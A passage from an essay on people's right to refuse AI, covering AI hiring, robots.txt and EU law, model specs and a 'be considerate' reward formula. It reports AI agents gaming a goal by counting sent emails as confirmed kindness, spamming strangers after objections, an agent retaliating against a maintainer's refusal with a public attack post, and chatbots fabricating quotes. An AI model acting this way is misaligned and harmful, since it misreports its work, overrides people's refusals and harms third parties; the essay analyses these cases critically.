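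Da Ros finds an early sign of a duty to use AI in a 2018 Ontario case. The judge criticized the hours a lawyer had billed for research and remarked that AI would have "significantly reduced" the preparation time. This is weak support for a duty, since the judge was deciding what the work should cost. A lawyer who refuses AI could satisfy the judge by charging for fewer hours.

A worker's right to refuse AI and a client's right to AI-assisted advice conflict less than they seem to. The client's claim is on the firm, and a firm with 30 employees can usually give the work to someone willing to use AI. The conflict is real for a professional who works alone or is the only one in the area. She should tell clients before they hire her that she works without AI, so they can decide whether her advice is still worth the price.

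Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use "right to AI" to mean the right of individuals and communities to help govern the AI systems that affect them. A person can exercise that right and still refuse to use AI. A workplace council that decides where AI belongs would benefit from including a few people who refuse to use it.

### Job seekers who need the tools they might refuse

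The bookkeeper can negotiate because the firm has already hired her. Title VII also covers job applicants, so in principle an applicant could ask for a religious exemption from AI screening. But she would have to know that the employer uses it, and she would have to reveal her objection before anyone had read her résumé. The legal limits on automated hiring offer her little more protection.

Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* how much harder refusal can be for some applicants. They interviewed 17 people, seven employed and ten unemployed, for about an hour each between June and September 2024. Most were fairly comfortable with digital technology, so the study may miss the people who have the most trouble with it.

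P9, a participant with low vision, avoided AI when applying for jobs because P9 did not want employers to screen applicants with it, and hoped to help set a standard. P9 worried that if a form asked whether an applicant drives, software might reject everyone who answered no, while a person might still offer an interview.

Imteyaz and colleagues attribute this reasoning to several participants but quote only P9 giving it. Another participant avoided AI because it had not been helpful, and a third had rarely used it for job hunting but was "astounded" by how well it worked. The study shows that some people refuse AI in the hope that employers will do the same, but not how common this is.

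P9 refused to use AI but could not stop employers from using it. P9 had applied for more than 20 jobs in the past year and was still unemployed. The participant who had rarely used AI found a job through an informational interview, and a family member helped write the résumé. This approach depended on having people who could help. Two cases are too few to establish whether avoiding AI hurts an applicant's chances.

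Other participants used AI to get past the screening. One pasted job advertisements into a word-cloud generator and put the most frequent terms in her cover letter. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. If employers' software rewards those words, each applicant who does this makes it harder for someone like P9 to compete, and similar pressure can build across an economy. The tools can also harm applicants, as when LinkedIn's AI kept crediting one woman with programming languages she did not know.

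Some participants also used AI for access. One used it on forms that a screen reader could not handle, photographing the screen so that an app could describe where the cursor was and which way to move it. Without AI, a blind applicant may have to find a sighted helper or abandon an application that a sighted person could still fill in. Only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers can complete applications on their own, according to earlier research that Imteyaz and colleagues cite.

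Nobody forces these applicants to use AI, but employers largely determine how much they lose by refusing. A form that works with a screen reader removes one reason to need AI, and US disability law already requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. Imteyaz and colleagues also propose showing applicants how the software has read their résumé before they submit it, and giving them an easy way to reach a person. With the preview, applicants wouldn't have to guess at keywords with ChatGPT, and access to a person is closer to what P9 wanted. Employers could also stop asking whether applicants drive when the job involves no driving.

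## Websites and projects that say no to AI crawlers and agents

An employee who objects to AI can ask her employer for an exemption, but someone who doesn't want AI companies to copy her website, or AI agents to write to her, often doesn't know which companies will visit or who runs the agents, so she has nobody to ask. People in this position mostly rely on public notices. Website owners can post a file to ask crawlers (programs that automatically visit and copy pages) to stay away, and software projects can announce that they don't accept code from bots.

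### What robots.txt can ask for

The oldest of these notices is robots.txt, a text file that a site's owner puts at a standard address on the site. *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a set of workshop slides, traces it to 1994, when the webmaster Martijn Koster came up with it because crawlers were overwhelming his site. Search engines adopted it voluntarily. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, made it a proposed standard only in 2022.

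The file is divided into groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and lists the parts of the site they may or may not visit. Suppose the bookkeeper runs a small website with tax tips for freelancers. She could open the whole site to search engines and close it to GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI. She could also keep all other crawlers out of one folder. If she never creates the file, crawlers are allowed to visit everything, according to Search Engine World.

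Site owners cannot use robots.txt to allow a company some uses of a page and forbid others, such as allowing search listings but not AI training, unless the company has created a separate name for each use. Google has done this with Google-Extended, which sites can block to keep their pages from being used to train Gemini models while staying in Google's search engine. Several proposed successors would let owners be more specific. One extends robots.txt with instructions for individual pages, an IETF working group formed in 2025 has been drafting a common vocabulary for AI preferences, and the Really Simple Licensing format adds payment terms.

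A robots.txt file cannot force a crawler to obey. The IETF's *RFC 9309*, the 2022 standard for these files, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization." Any consequences for ignoring the rules come from elsewhere, such as copyright law.

### How Europe gives the request legal force

In the EU, copyright law can give a refusal legal effect. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organizations and institutions such as libraries may mine works for scientific research even if the rightsholder objects.

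Courts have been strict about how publishers reserve their rights. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against Dutch publishers that had objected to a news-monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt files blocked certain AI crawlers by name, and the court did not accept this as a reservation of rights against everyone else.

A German photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset for AI training. The agency that displayed the picture had banned automated copying in its terms of use, which were written in ordinary English. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that ordinary language might count as machine-readable now that AI can interpret it. The appeal court ruled against him in December 2025, holding that the ban was not machine-readable in 2021 because machines could not yet reliably interpret it.

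Rightsholders did better in Munich, where a court held OpenAI liable in November 2025 because its models had memorized song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court decided that the text and data mining exception does not cover storing a work inside a model like this. The ruling helps people whose work a model can reproduce, but most web pages leave no recognizable trace in a model.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement a year later. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise the regulator that they will follow robots.txt.

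If the bookkeeper lives in Germany, she should therefore address her reservation to all crawlers and put it in a form that software can read. Enforcing it would be hard, because she would have to show that a company copied her pages, and developers publish only summaries of their training data.

### How many sites refuse, and how often crawlers comply

The share of sites that refuse AI crawlers depends heavily on which sites one counts. Ahrefs, a company that analyzes web traffic, found in 2025 that around 6% of about 140 million websites blocked GPTBot, the AI crawler blocked most often. The marketing firm BuzzStream checked the robots.txt files of 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025. Of these, 79% blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data, and 71% blocked at least one that fetches pages to answer users' questions.

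Unlike news publishers, most site owners have no technical staff and no articles they hope to license, so the 6% doesn't show that the other 94% agree to training. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2025) surveyed 203 professional artists. Nearly all wanted a tool to keep AI crawlers away, but more than half had never heard of robots.txt. Most of the artists' websites the paper examined also ran on hosting services that don't let customers edit the file. As with consumer opt-outs, a low rate of refusal reflects how people are offered the choice more than what they want.

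Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt rules on their institution's sites over 40 days and compared the behavior of 130 bots that identified themselves. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that the bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. This kind of evidence is more reliable because the researchers controlled the rules, but it covers only one university's sites, and bots that hide their identity are harder to study.

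TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reports that the share of AI bot requests for pages that robots.txt disallows rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits if publishers worry about this, and a few aggressive crawlers could account for much of the increase. Even so, both sources suggest that a site owner who relies on robots.txt alone will get some unwanted bots.

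The disagreement is partly about what counts as a crawler. Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, say robots.txt generally doesn't apply when a user has asked their software to open a particular page, because the software is then acting like a browser. This is reasonable when one reader opens one page, but less so when a single question makes an agent open 200 pages that nobody will look at.

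### A thank-you email on Christmas Day

Refusing to be contacted raises a different problem, because the first unwanted message usually arrives before the recipient has had any reason to refuse.

In its AI Village project, the nonprofit Sage has run a group of AI agents since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and the operators set the group a new goal most weeks. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message that started the week of December 22. In it, the operators asked the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

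The agents mostly wrote thank-you emails to strangers. They soon began counting an act as complete once they had checked that the message was sent, which was much easier than finding out whether anyone welcomed it. According to AI Digest's AI-written summary of the week, they had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day. The one confirmed positive response was from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada.

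One of that day's messages went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructs the events from the project's public logs. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the records of a public software project. It wrote six paragraphs praising his career, confirmed that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59, and began to look for its next recipient. Pike responded furiously on social media. He accused the industry of ruining the planet and objected to its "vile machines" thanking him for simpler software.

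Pike had not told the AI Village to leave him alone, so the agent did not override a refusal. But it had reasons to hesitate, since he had not given it his address and Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* describes him as a skeptical commentator on the hype about language models. The agent had researched his achievements in detail but apparently had not considered whether he would want to hear from an AI.

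The agent may also have been warned directly. Dan Abramov, another programmer, wrote to the agents that spamming people is not kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed the matter. AI Digest's timeline dates the discovery of this complaint to 18:10 on Christmas Day, 33 minutes before the email to Pike. If that is right, the agent kept sending emails after a recipient had objected. However, the same entry includes the reply "Stop" from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and the agent's own log shows that it emailed him at 18:28. The 18:10 time is therefore probably wrong for at least one of the two complaints.

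The operators had more warning than the agent. In November they had reported that their agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, many of them to invented addresses. They had still not told the agents to stop emailing strangers, and Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, acknowledged to Willison that they should probably have done so sooner.

On December 26, the AI Village project told its agents not to send unsolicited emails. Soon afterward, Binksmith also ruled out comments and code contributions on GitHub, the code-sharing website. By June 2026 the project had a stricter system, which Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. To contact a person, an agent must submit the recipient and the message for a human to approve or reject. The agent needs no approval to answer someone who wrote first.

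The operators approve a message if they expect it to provide substantial value to the recipient. This corrects for the agents' tendency to overestimate how welcome they are, but it doesn't account for whether the recipient objects to AI. A useful bug report could pass the test and still reach someone who wants nothing to do with AI agents. The operators could add a quick check for public statements objecting to contact from AI agents and keep a list of people who have asked them to stop.

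Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, which is probably true of each one. Willison objected that no human had decided to take up a stranger's time. Such emails also add up quickly. Rich Hickey, the creator of the programming language Clojure, received a similar message and published a sarcastic reply (Hickey, *Thanks AI!*). In May 2026 the writer Robin Sloan reported a sharp rise in promotional emails that an AI had evidently customized for hundreds of recipients (Sloan 2026, *Laying it on thick*). A programmer would get between five and six such emails a day, on average, if 2,000 people each let an agent write to her just once a year.

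The email to Pike met the duty to tell people that AI is involved. It gave the sender's name as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and ended with a notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system whose conversations are public by default. But someone who wanted no contact with AI would have had to write to one, probably in public, to be left alone.

### An agent answers a refusal with an attack

Six weeks later, on February 10, 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used charting program maintained largely by volunteers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, explicitly refused the submission because the agent's website identified it as an AI and the task was meant for humans.

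*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) is the agent's own account of its response. The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a change of his that made some code 25% faster, while its own change was expected to give a 36% speedup. It then published a post accusing him of hypocrisy, ego and insecurity, and linked to it from the closed submission. The lessons it recorded included "research is weaponizable".

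The comparison missed the reason for the refusal. Matplotlib marks some easy tasks as good for first-time contributors, including this one. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent longer describing and testing the improvement than he would have spent making the change himself. He left it undone so that a beginner could learn from it, which wouldn't be possible if an agent finished it first. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adopting, whoever submitted it.

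The task was labeled for beginners and its discussion reserved it for people, but Matplotlib's general rules were less clear. A copy of its *Contributing guide* from November 2025 asks contributors not to post AI output as comments and to understand any code that AI helped them write, but it has no explicit rule about agents. By February 23, the guide strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents, in wording that Golin (2026) proposed for another software project. So the agent could perhaps have misunderstood the rules when it submitted its code, but not when it wrote the attack, because Shambaugh had just told it the rules.

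The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes asking the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, run a blog and manage its own work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality contained the phrase "scientific programming God" and instructions to push back, not to stand down if it was right, and not to be an asshole. The operator denied ordering or reviewing the attack and, after the complaints began, told the agent to act more professionally.

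Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed the attack and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The activity record favors the first explanation because it shows work day and night for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in, but it doesn't rule out an instruction from the operator during that time. Either way, the operator chose a combative personality, discouraged the agent from asking for help and left it running for six days after the attack.

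The agent soon published an apology (copy at Longterm Wiki), but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code elsewhere. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account then became inactive. He has since called for rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and make those owners liable (Shambaugh). Tracing matters here because he didn't know whom to complain to. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything the agent was doing.

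Of the five duties, this agent most clearly broke the duty not to penalize a refusal. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had read only its version. He was unusually well prepared because he understood how such agents work and had time to publish a reply the same day. A volunteer with less knowledge or confidence might have accepted the code to avoid trouble.

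Neither operator had told their agent what to do when a person does not want its help. Developers also have rules on how their models should treat third parties, but these evidently did not stop either agent. An operator could fill the gap with a short instruction to stop when someone declines, report the refusal to the operator, and not contact the person again or write about them.

### Rules for agents to read

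Matplotlib has kept its ban on AI agents. Its *Contributing guide* now lists agents that interact directly with the project as an unacceptable use of AI, and maintainers close AI-generated submissions for beginners' tasks. People may still use AI to understand existing code, get ideas and proofread their comments. The project has refused some uses of the technology and kept others, much as some Amish churches allow a telephone in the shop but not in the house.

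Other projects have similar rules. NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting code autonomously and asks people not to let AI speak for them when dealing with the developers. A template from Scientific Python, a group that supports such projects, includes the sentence "Autonomous agents may not contribute." One reason for these rules is that an agent can produce a change in minutes, but a volunteer still has to check it, and the number of volunteers does not grow with the number of agents.

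The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has written rules for agents to read. Under these rules, an agent that cannot follow one should stop and say which, without trying to work around it. This design is sensible because an agent can read a project's rules before every contribution. However, the agent's operator can still tell it to ignore them.

### Why opt-outs work badly here

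An opt-out suits an existing relationship, such as that between a bank and its customer. The bank can describe what it plans to do, and the customer can object before it happens. Crawlers and agents have no such relationship with the people they reach, so anyone who wants to refuse has to act first. Pike would have had to announce in advance that he did not want praise from machines, which few people would think of doing.

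She also has to refuse every system separately, or hope that a general notice reaches them all. The Dutch publishers lost because they had listed only some crawlers. Even a general notice is only as good as its least careful reader. If 20 companies' crawlers visit the bookkeeper's site and each has a 95% chance of respecting her file, the chance that all of them do is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that each company behaves independently. But one company can pass her pages on to all the others by copying them into a shared dataset.

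If a site owner blocks AI crawlers today, that doesn't affect the copies they made last year or what models learned from them. She has even less control over the posts she left on a tax forum, because the forum's owner controls its robots.txt. She might want to refuse while the owner is negotiating to sell the forum's archive to an AI company.

| Way to refuse | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
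| robots.txt | Whoever runs the site | Crawlers can ignore it |
| EU copyright reservation | The rightsholder | Hard to prove a breach; does not bind scientific research |
| Blocking crawlers on the server | The site or its hosting company | Misses disguised crawlers and may stop welcome ones |
| A project's rules on contributions | The project | Depends on agents reading them and operators caring |
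| Asking an operator to stop | Anyone who can identify the operator | Comes after the first contact |

Changing the default would help site owners more than giving them better ways to object. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers on new sites unless the owner allows them. This gives small site owners the same protection as large publishers, even if they have never heard of robots.txt.

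By default, an agent should not write to strangers unless a person has approved that message, as the AI Village now requires. The Village's agents also drafted a website where people could ask them for help. If people made contact first, someone who refuses AI would never have to do anything to be left alone.

Blocking AI agents can also harm the person who does it, however. Shambaugh's blog was set up to keep them out when the technology magazine Ars Technica covered the attack on him. The article contained quotations he had never written, and the magazine admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot could not open his page and made up plausible sentences. By then he had tried and failed to turn the block off. An AI system should report when it cannot read a page, and a developer that lets it guess instead penalizes people for blocking it.

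### May anyone read what is public?

One objection is that anyone who publishes something has agreed to let others read it. Nobody needs permission to read the bookkeeper's tax tips, learn from them and advise a friend. Copyright protects her wording but not the facts, and society would be much worse off if authors could choose who learns from them. Search engines and web archives also exist because copying a public page is normally acceptable. In June 2025, two US federal judges found that training AI on books could be fair use in the cases before them, although one refused to excuse a company for keeping pirated copies.

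This is a strong argument against giving the bookkeeper control over what anyone may learn or say. She cannot reasonably demand that a chatbot never mention a tax rule just because it appears on her site. The argument is weaker as a defense of ignoring a clear request. Unlike a friend who reads her page, a developer can use it to build a service that answers the same question for millions of people, who then have no reason to visit her site. She also published some of her posts years before anyone trained chatbots on them, so she can't have meaningfully agreed to that use. And a developer loses almost nothing by leaving out one small site.

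Refusal does more harm when many good sources refuse together. Models would then be trained on whatever remains, which may be less accurate, and everyone who relies on them would be worse off. A society could have good reason to limit refusal for material such as laws, safety warnings and publicly funded research, but the case is much weaker for a personal blog or an artist's portfolio.

Public availability is an even weaker justification for contact. Being able to find someone's address does not give an agent permission to write to them, and an agent was not entitled to search Shambaugh's contributions for material against him just because they were public.

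### People who need AI to read and write

A blanket refusal can also shut out people who did nothing to provoke it. Some blind job seekers use AI to get through forms that their screen readers cannot handle. A website that blocks every automated visitor may block software that describes its pictures to blind readers or simplifies its text. The owner probably wanted to keep out companies that collect training data and didn't consider people who rely on such software.

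Software projects face the same problem with language. When Golin proposed that the operating system NuttX adopt Matplotlib's rules, a contributor objected that AI can help non-native English speakers explain their changes, and that letting an agent submit the result is a natural next step. Golin accepted AI help with explanations but not submission by an agent, because no human would then be involved. Matplotlib and NumPy also allow AI for translation.

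A programmer who cannot use her hands might rely on an agent to operate GitHub for her. Matplotlib's ban on agents that interact directly with the project would cover her if maintainers applied it literally. They could make an exception when a person has read and approved each message and will answer questions about it. The maintainers would still be dealing with a human who has learned something about their project, which was why they kept the beginners' tasks.

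Websites can sensibly distinguish between software that fetches a page for one person who asked for it and software that collects pages for a company's own use. A site owner can block the collecting software without shutting out a blind reader who uses the other kind, provided that developers give the two different names and do not keep the pages fetched for readers as training data. If developers do keep those pages, owners who object to training will have good reason to block both.

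## What developers tell their models about people who do not want AI

The agents that thanked Rob Pike and attacked Scott Shambaugh had no instructions from their operators about people who want nothing to do with AI. In such cases, an agent's behavior depends largely on how the developer trained its model. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave and train the models to follow it. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Neither document appears to mention people who refuse AI, so one has to infer how a model should treat them from rules written for other purposes.

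### Whose instructions count

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of principals whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users (The Decoder). Everyone else is a third party, but Anthropic wants Claude to care about their wellbeing too. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

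OpenAI ranks rules by who can change them. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Below these come developer rules, user rules, and guidelines that give way when the context makes it obvious that they should. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gave no authority to quoted text or tool outputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to treat instructions from outsiders as information, not as commands.

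Developers tell their agents not to take orders from third parties, since otherwise anyone could take over an agent by hiding orders in a web page. But this also means that when a shopkeeper says "don't call again", the agent treats it as information about what he wants, not as an order. The developer decides how much that should matter when the agent's user wants something else.

OpenAI's most relevant rule concerns side effects. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) ("OpenAI revises its Model Spec") reports that GPT needs explicit and specific permission before it affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms. OpenAI moved this rule from the root level to the user level in October. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the move changed little in practice. The larger problem for someone who refuses AI is that the user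 gives this permission, not the person affected.

OpenAI also does not want GPT to take the refuser's side on its own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. This protects the shopkeeper from a model that has concluded everyone would be better off using AI, but it also makes it harder for a model to overrule a user for the shopkeeper's sake.

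### Pluralism and existing ways of life

Anthropic comes closest to addressing people who refuse AI in a passage on pluralism. It wants people of many traditions, religions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude's presence, and it says Claude should be wary of flattening the world's diversity and should honor existing boundaries, institutions and forms of life. Anthropic also compares Claude to a newcomer who should be careful not to casually override what was already there.

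An Amish church's rule against AI is clearly part of an existing form of life. But the passage assumes that Claude can be present in a way that people would welcome, and some people object to its presence however well it behaves. Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly, but the sensible inference is that Claude should stay away from these people unless they approach it.

OpenAI organizes the new Spec around five values for GPT: serving what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. 日本時事新聞 reports that they are not meant to limit the range of human values GPT should respect. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care means considering the circumstances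 of those affected. OpenAI also keeps its older "red lines", which forbid using its models for manipulation or undermining human autonomy.

The guidance on agency is most useful to people who limit their use of AI without giving it up. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception, rather than placing the order at once or flatly refusing. A user who had asked GPT not to write their valentines could expect the same treatment. Someone who never uses GPT can't give it such an instruction, and so has less say in how it behaves than someone who uses it a little.

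People who do not want AI could tell OpenAI directly. The company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). However, people who avoid AI are probably among the least likely to read the Model Spec and respond.

### Must an AI say that it is one?

Anthropic tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI tells its models to be honest, including about what they do, which is hard to reconcile with letting a stranger believe that GPT is human. But people who refuse AI need to be told when they are talking to one, because a natural-sounding voice may give them no reason to ask.

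Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the start of the first interaction. This year's delay to the rules for high-risk systems did not postpone this duty. It protects anyone the system interacts with, including a shopkeeper who gets a call from someone else's AI agent.

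The main exception applies when the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This exception should apply less often as synthetic voices improve. The Act does not entitle the shopkeeper to a human caller or prohibit the agent from calling him, so he learns that the caller is an AI only after he picks up the phone.

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. But American law on telephone calls can be stricter than the EU's disclosure rule. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need consent before using one to call a mobile phone, and often to call a home.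 The rule usually doesn't cover a shop's landline. It is also less clear how a law aimed at mass calling applies to an agent that makes one call for one customer.

### A clockmaker who will not deal with AI

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to book a repair with a local clockmaker. When he hears that the caller is an AI, he says he doesn't deal with AI but she is welcome to call him herself. The agent reports this, and she tells it to keep calling until he gives in.

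Under the Model Spec, the agent would first check whether a higher rule forbids the calls. Root rules cover violations of the law, and repeatedly calling someone who has asked the caller to stop can be illegal harassment, but one more call rarely would be. The agent would then consider side effects. Calling again after a clear refusal arguably goes beyond social norms, but the user has explicitly told it to. The Spec also has a new default of following the norms of the situation, and a good human assistant would not pester a tradesman. But most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users can change, as Constantin points out.

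The agent should at least warn her that another call may annoy him so much that he refuses to repair the clock. Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's position as letting people make foolish choices after a warning. That makes sense when the user bears the consequences, but here the clockmaker bears them too.

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment. The clockmaker has not consented, Claude itself would be making the calls, and the calls could succeed only by wearing him down. But one more call would do him little harm, and Anthropic warns Claude that being unhelpful has downsides too. Claude would probably decline to call again and say so openly. It could then give the user his number and opening hours, or write a short description of the fault for her to read to him.

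| What the user asks for | Claude, under the constitution | GPT, under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| A first call, with no known objection | Make the call | Make the call |
| One more call after he refuses | Probably decline and suggest she call | Possibly call, after a warning |
| A call every hour until he agrees | Decline | Decline, as likely harassment |
| A call in which the agent poses as her nephew | Decline, because it deceives him | Decline, because it is dishonest |
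| Arguments she can put to him herself | Help | Help |

These entries are interpretations, not test results, and a model may not do what its developer intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The second row matters most for people who refuse AI, because most unwanted contact falls well short of harassment. OpenAI could settle that case by adding to the Spec that a user's permission does not override another person's earlier refusal.

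The refusal means only that this user has to spend a few minutes on the phone. It would be more serious if she were deaf or unable to speak and relied on the agent to make her calls. US disability law requires shops to accept calls through a relay service, in which an operator speaks for the caller. A human operator could satisfy both the user and the shop, so the agent should suggest one where the service exists. Where it doesn't, she has a stronger claim to have the agent call than someone who merely finds it convenient.

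### What if she asks for arguments instead?

Now suppose the user instead asks the agent for arguments that might change the clockmaker's mind about AI. She plans to bring them up when she visits the shop.

OpenAI and Anthropic would both let an agent help a user make the case for AI to someone who refuses to deal with it. People are free to try to persuade one another, and refusing to deal with AI does not give someone a right never to hear the case for it. Newsroom America reports that users may explicitly ask GPT to take a particular perspective. Anthropic treats a persuasive essay written on request differently from a statement of Claude's own views, so Claude can help without pretending to agree with the user.

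The agent should still not invent facts or use his weaknesses against him. If she mentions that his wife died last month, the agent should not suggest she tell him a chatbot would make him less lonely. It would also help her to hear the best reasons for his position. If he worries about his customers' privacy, for example, an argument about convenience won't do much to persuade him. One or two sentences on his reasons would be enough, since OpenAI also warns GPT against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

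If his customer repeats sentences a chatbot wrote, the clockmaker might object that he is dealing with AI anyway. He has a point, but he can answer her, ask what she herself thinks, or change the subject. She also has to spend her own time talking to him, which limits how often this can happen.

The case would be different if a software company asked a model to write a tailored argument to each of 5,000 shopkeepers who had declined its product. Each message might be honest, but nobody at the company would have thought about the particular shopkeeper receiving it. OpenAI's red lines rule out manipulation at scale, but honest persuasion is not obviously manipulation. Here too, a rule against contacting people again after they decline would be more useful.

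### Putting consideration for others into a formula

Neither company gives its model a precise test for when to leave someone alone. Some researchers have tried to write one. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, work with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to maximize a numerical reward. A system with a reward only for its own task has no reason to care what it does to others along the way. They therefore add a term for how well others can do once the system has finished:

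reward = α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here r₁ is the reward for the system's own task, and s′ is the state in which it leaves the world. Each V is one possibility for how well others will fare from that state, and P(V) is the probability that it is correct. The system adds the second term only when it finishes. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the system's own task and on other people, so the system ignores everyone else if α₂ is zero.

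Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds. In one, two agents work at the same time, share the only key to a factory, and each lose a point per step. This version uses the second agent's actual rewards instead of V. When the first agent gave those rewards no weight, it left with the key, and the agents scored −24 and −123. When it gave them a small weight, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the second agent's by 90, to −33. The first agent therefore returns the key once that weight, α₂, exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ is above 1, it also lets the second agent go first, which lowers its own score by another 8 points and raises the second agent's by 8.

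The clockmaker's case can be put in the same form, with invented numbers. Booking the repair by phone is worth 10 points to the agent, and asking the user to call is worth 6 because it takes up her time. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the clockmaker objects to AI, in which case a call costs him 20 points. Otherwise it costs him nothing. With γ and both coefficients set to 1:

Call him: 10 + (0.1 × −20) + (0.9 × 0) = 8

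Ask the user to call: 6

So the agent calls. Once he has said that he objects, the probability that he objects rises to 100%, a second call is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the agent does not call again. The formula gives the right result in this example. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a more cautious version that counts only the worst possibility. Under that version even the first call is worth −10, so the agent would never call anyone who might object that strongly.

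The result depends on a call making the clockmaker worse off. If the agent measures his welfare by his income, and a booking would earn him money worth 5 points, the call is worth 10 + 5 = 15, and the formula rewards the agent for ignoring his refusal. A version of the formula that only subtracts points for harm doesn't protect him either. A call that raises his income does no harm on this measure, so the agent still chooses 10 points over 6.

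The formula therefore misses refusals that leave the refuser worse off, as many serious ones do. It would treat a clockmaker who turns away paying customers on principle as someone the agent could help. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that rewards the agent for keeping other people's options open. This version has the same problem when someone gives up an option on purpose. The agent might set up an online booking page that the clockmaker never wanted.

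The agent could include the clockmaker's wish to avoid AI in V, but it would first have to learn about that wish. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for getting realistic estimates of what others value, or for comparing people whose rewards are on different scales. If the agent gives the clockmaker's objection 3 points instead of 20, it calls him again.

Making the agent care more about others does not solve this. In another of their examples, Alice loses 20 points when someone walks through her garden, and the agent loses 50 if it builds a fence. With a caring coefficient of 10 for Alice, her loss counts as 200, so the agent builds the fence. Bob then has to take a longer route, and nobody has asked Alice whether she wants a fence.

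The follow-up moves further from what a refuser wants. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) apply the formula to pluralistic alignment, or fitting an AI system's behavior to diverse human values. In their view, an agent should try to increase the welfare of the whole group and protect people's agency to that end, but it need not conform to other people's preferences or to social norms. They suggest ways to give more weight to whoever is worst off, which helps a refuser if the agent counts that person as badly off. A hundred people who would like to book online might still outweigh a contented clockmaker with few customers.

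### Boundaries

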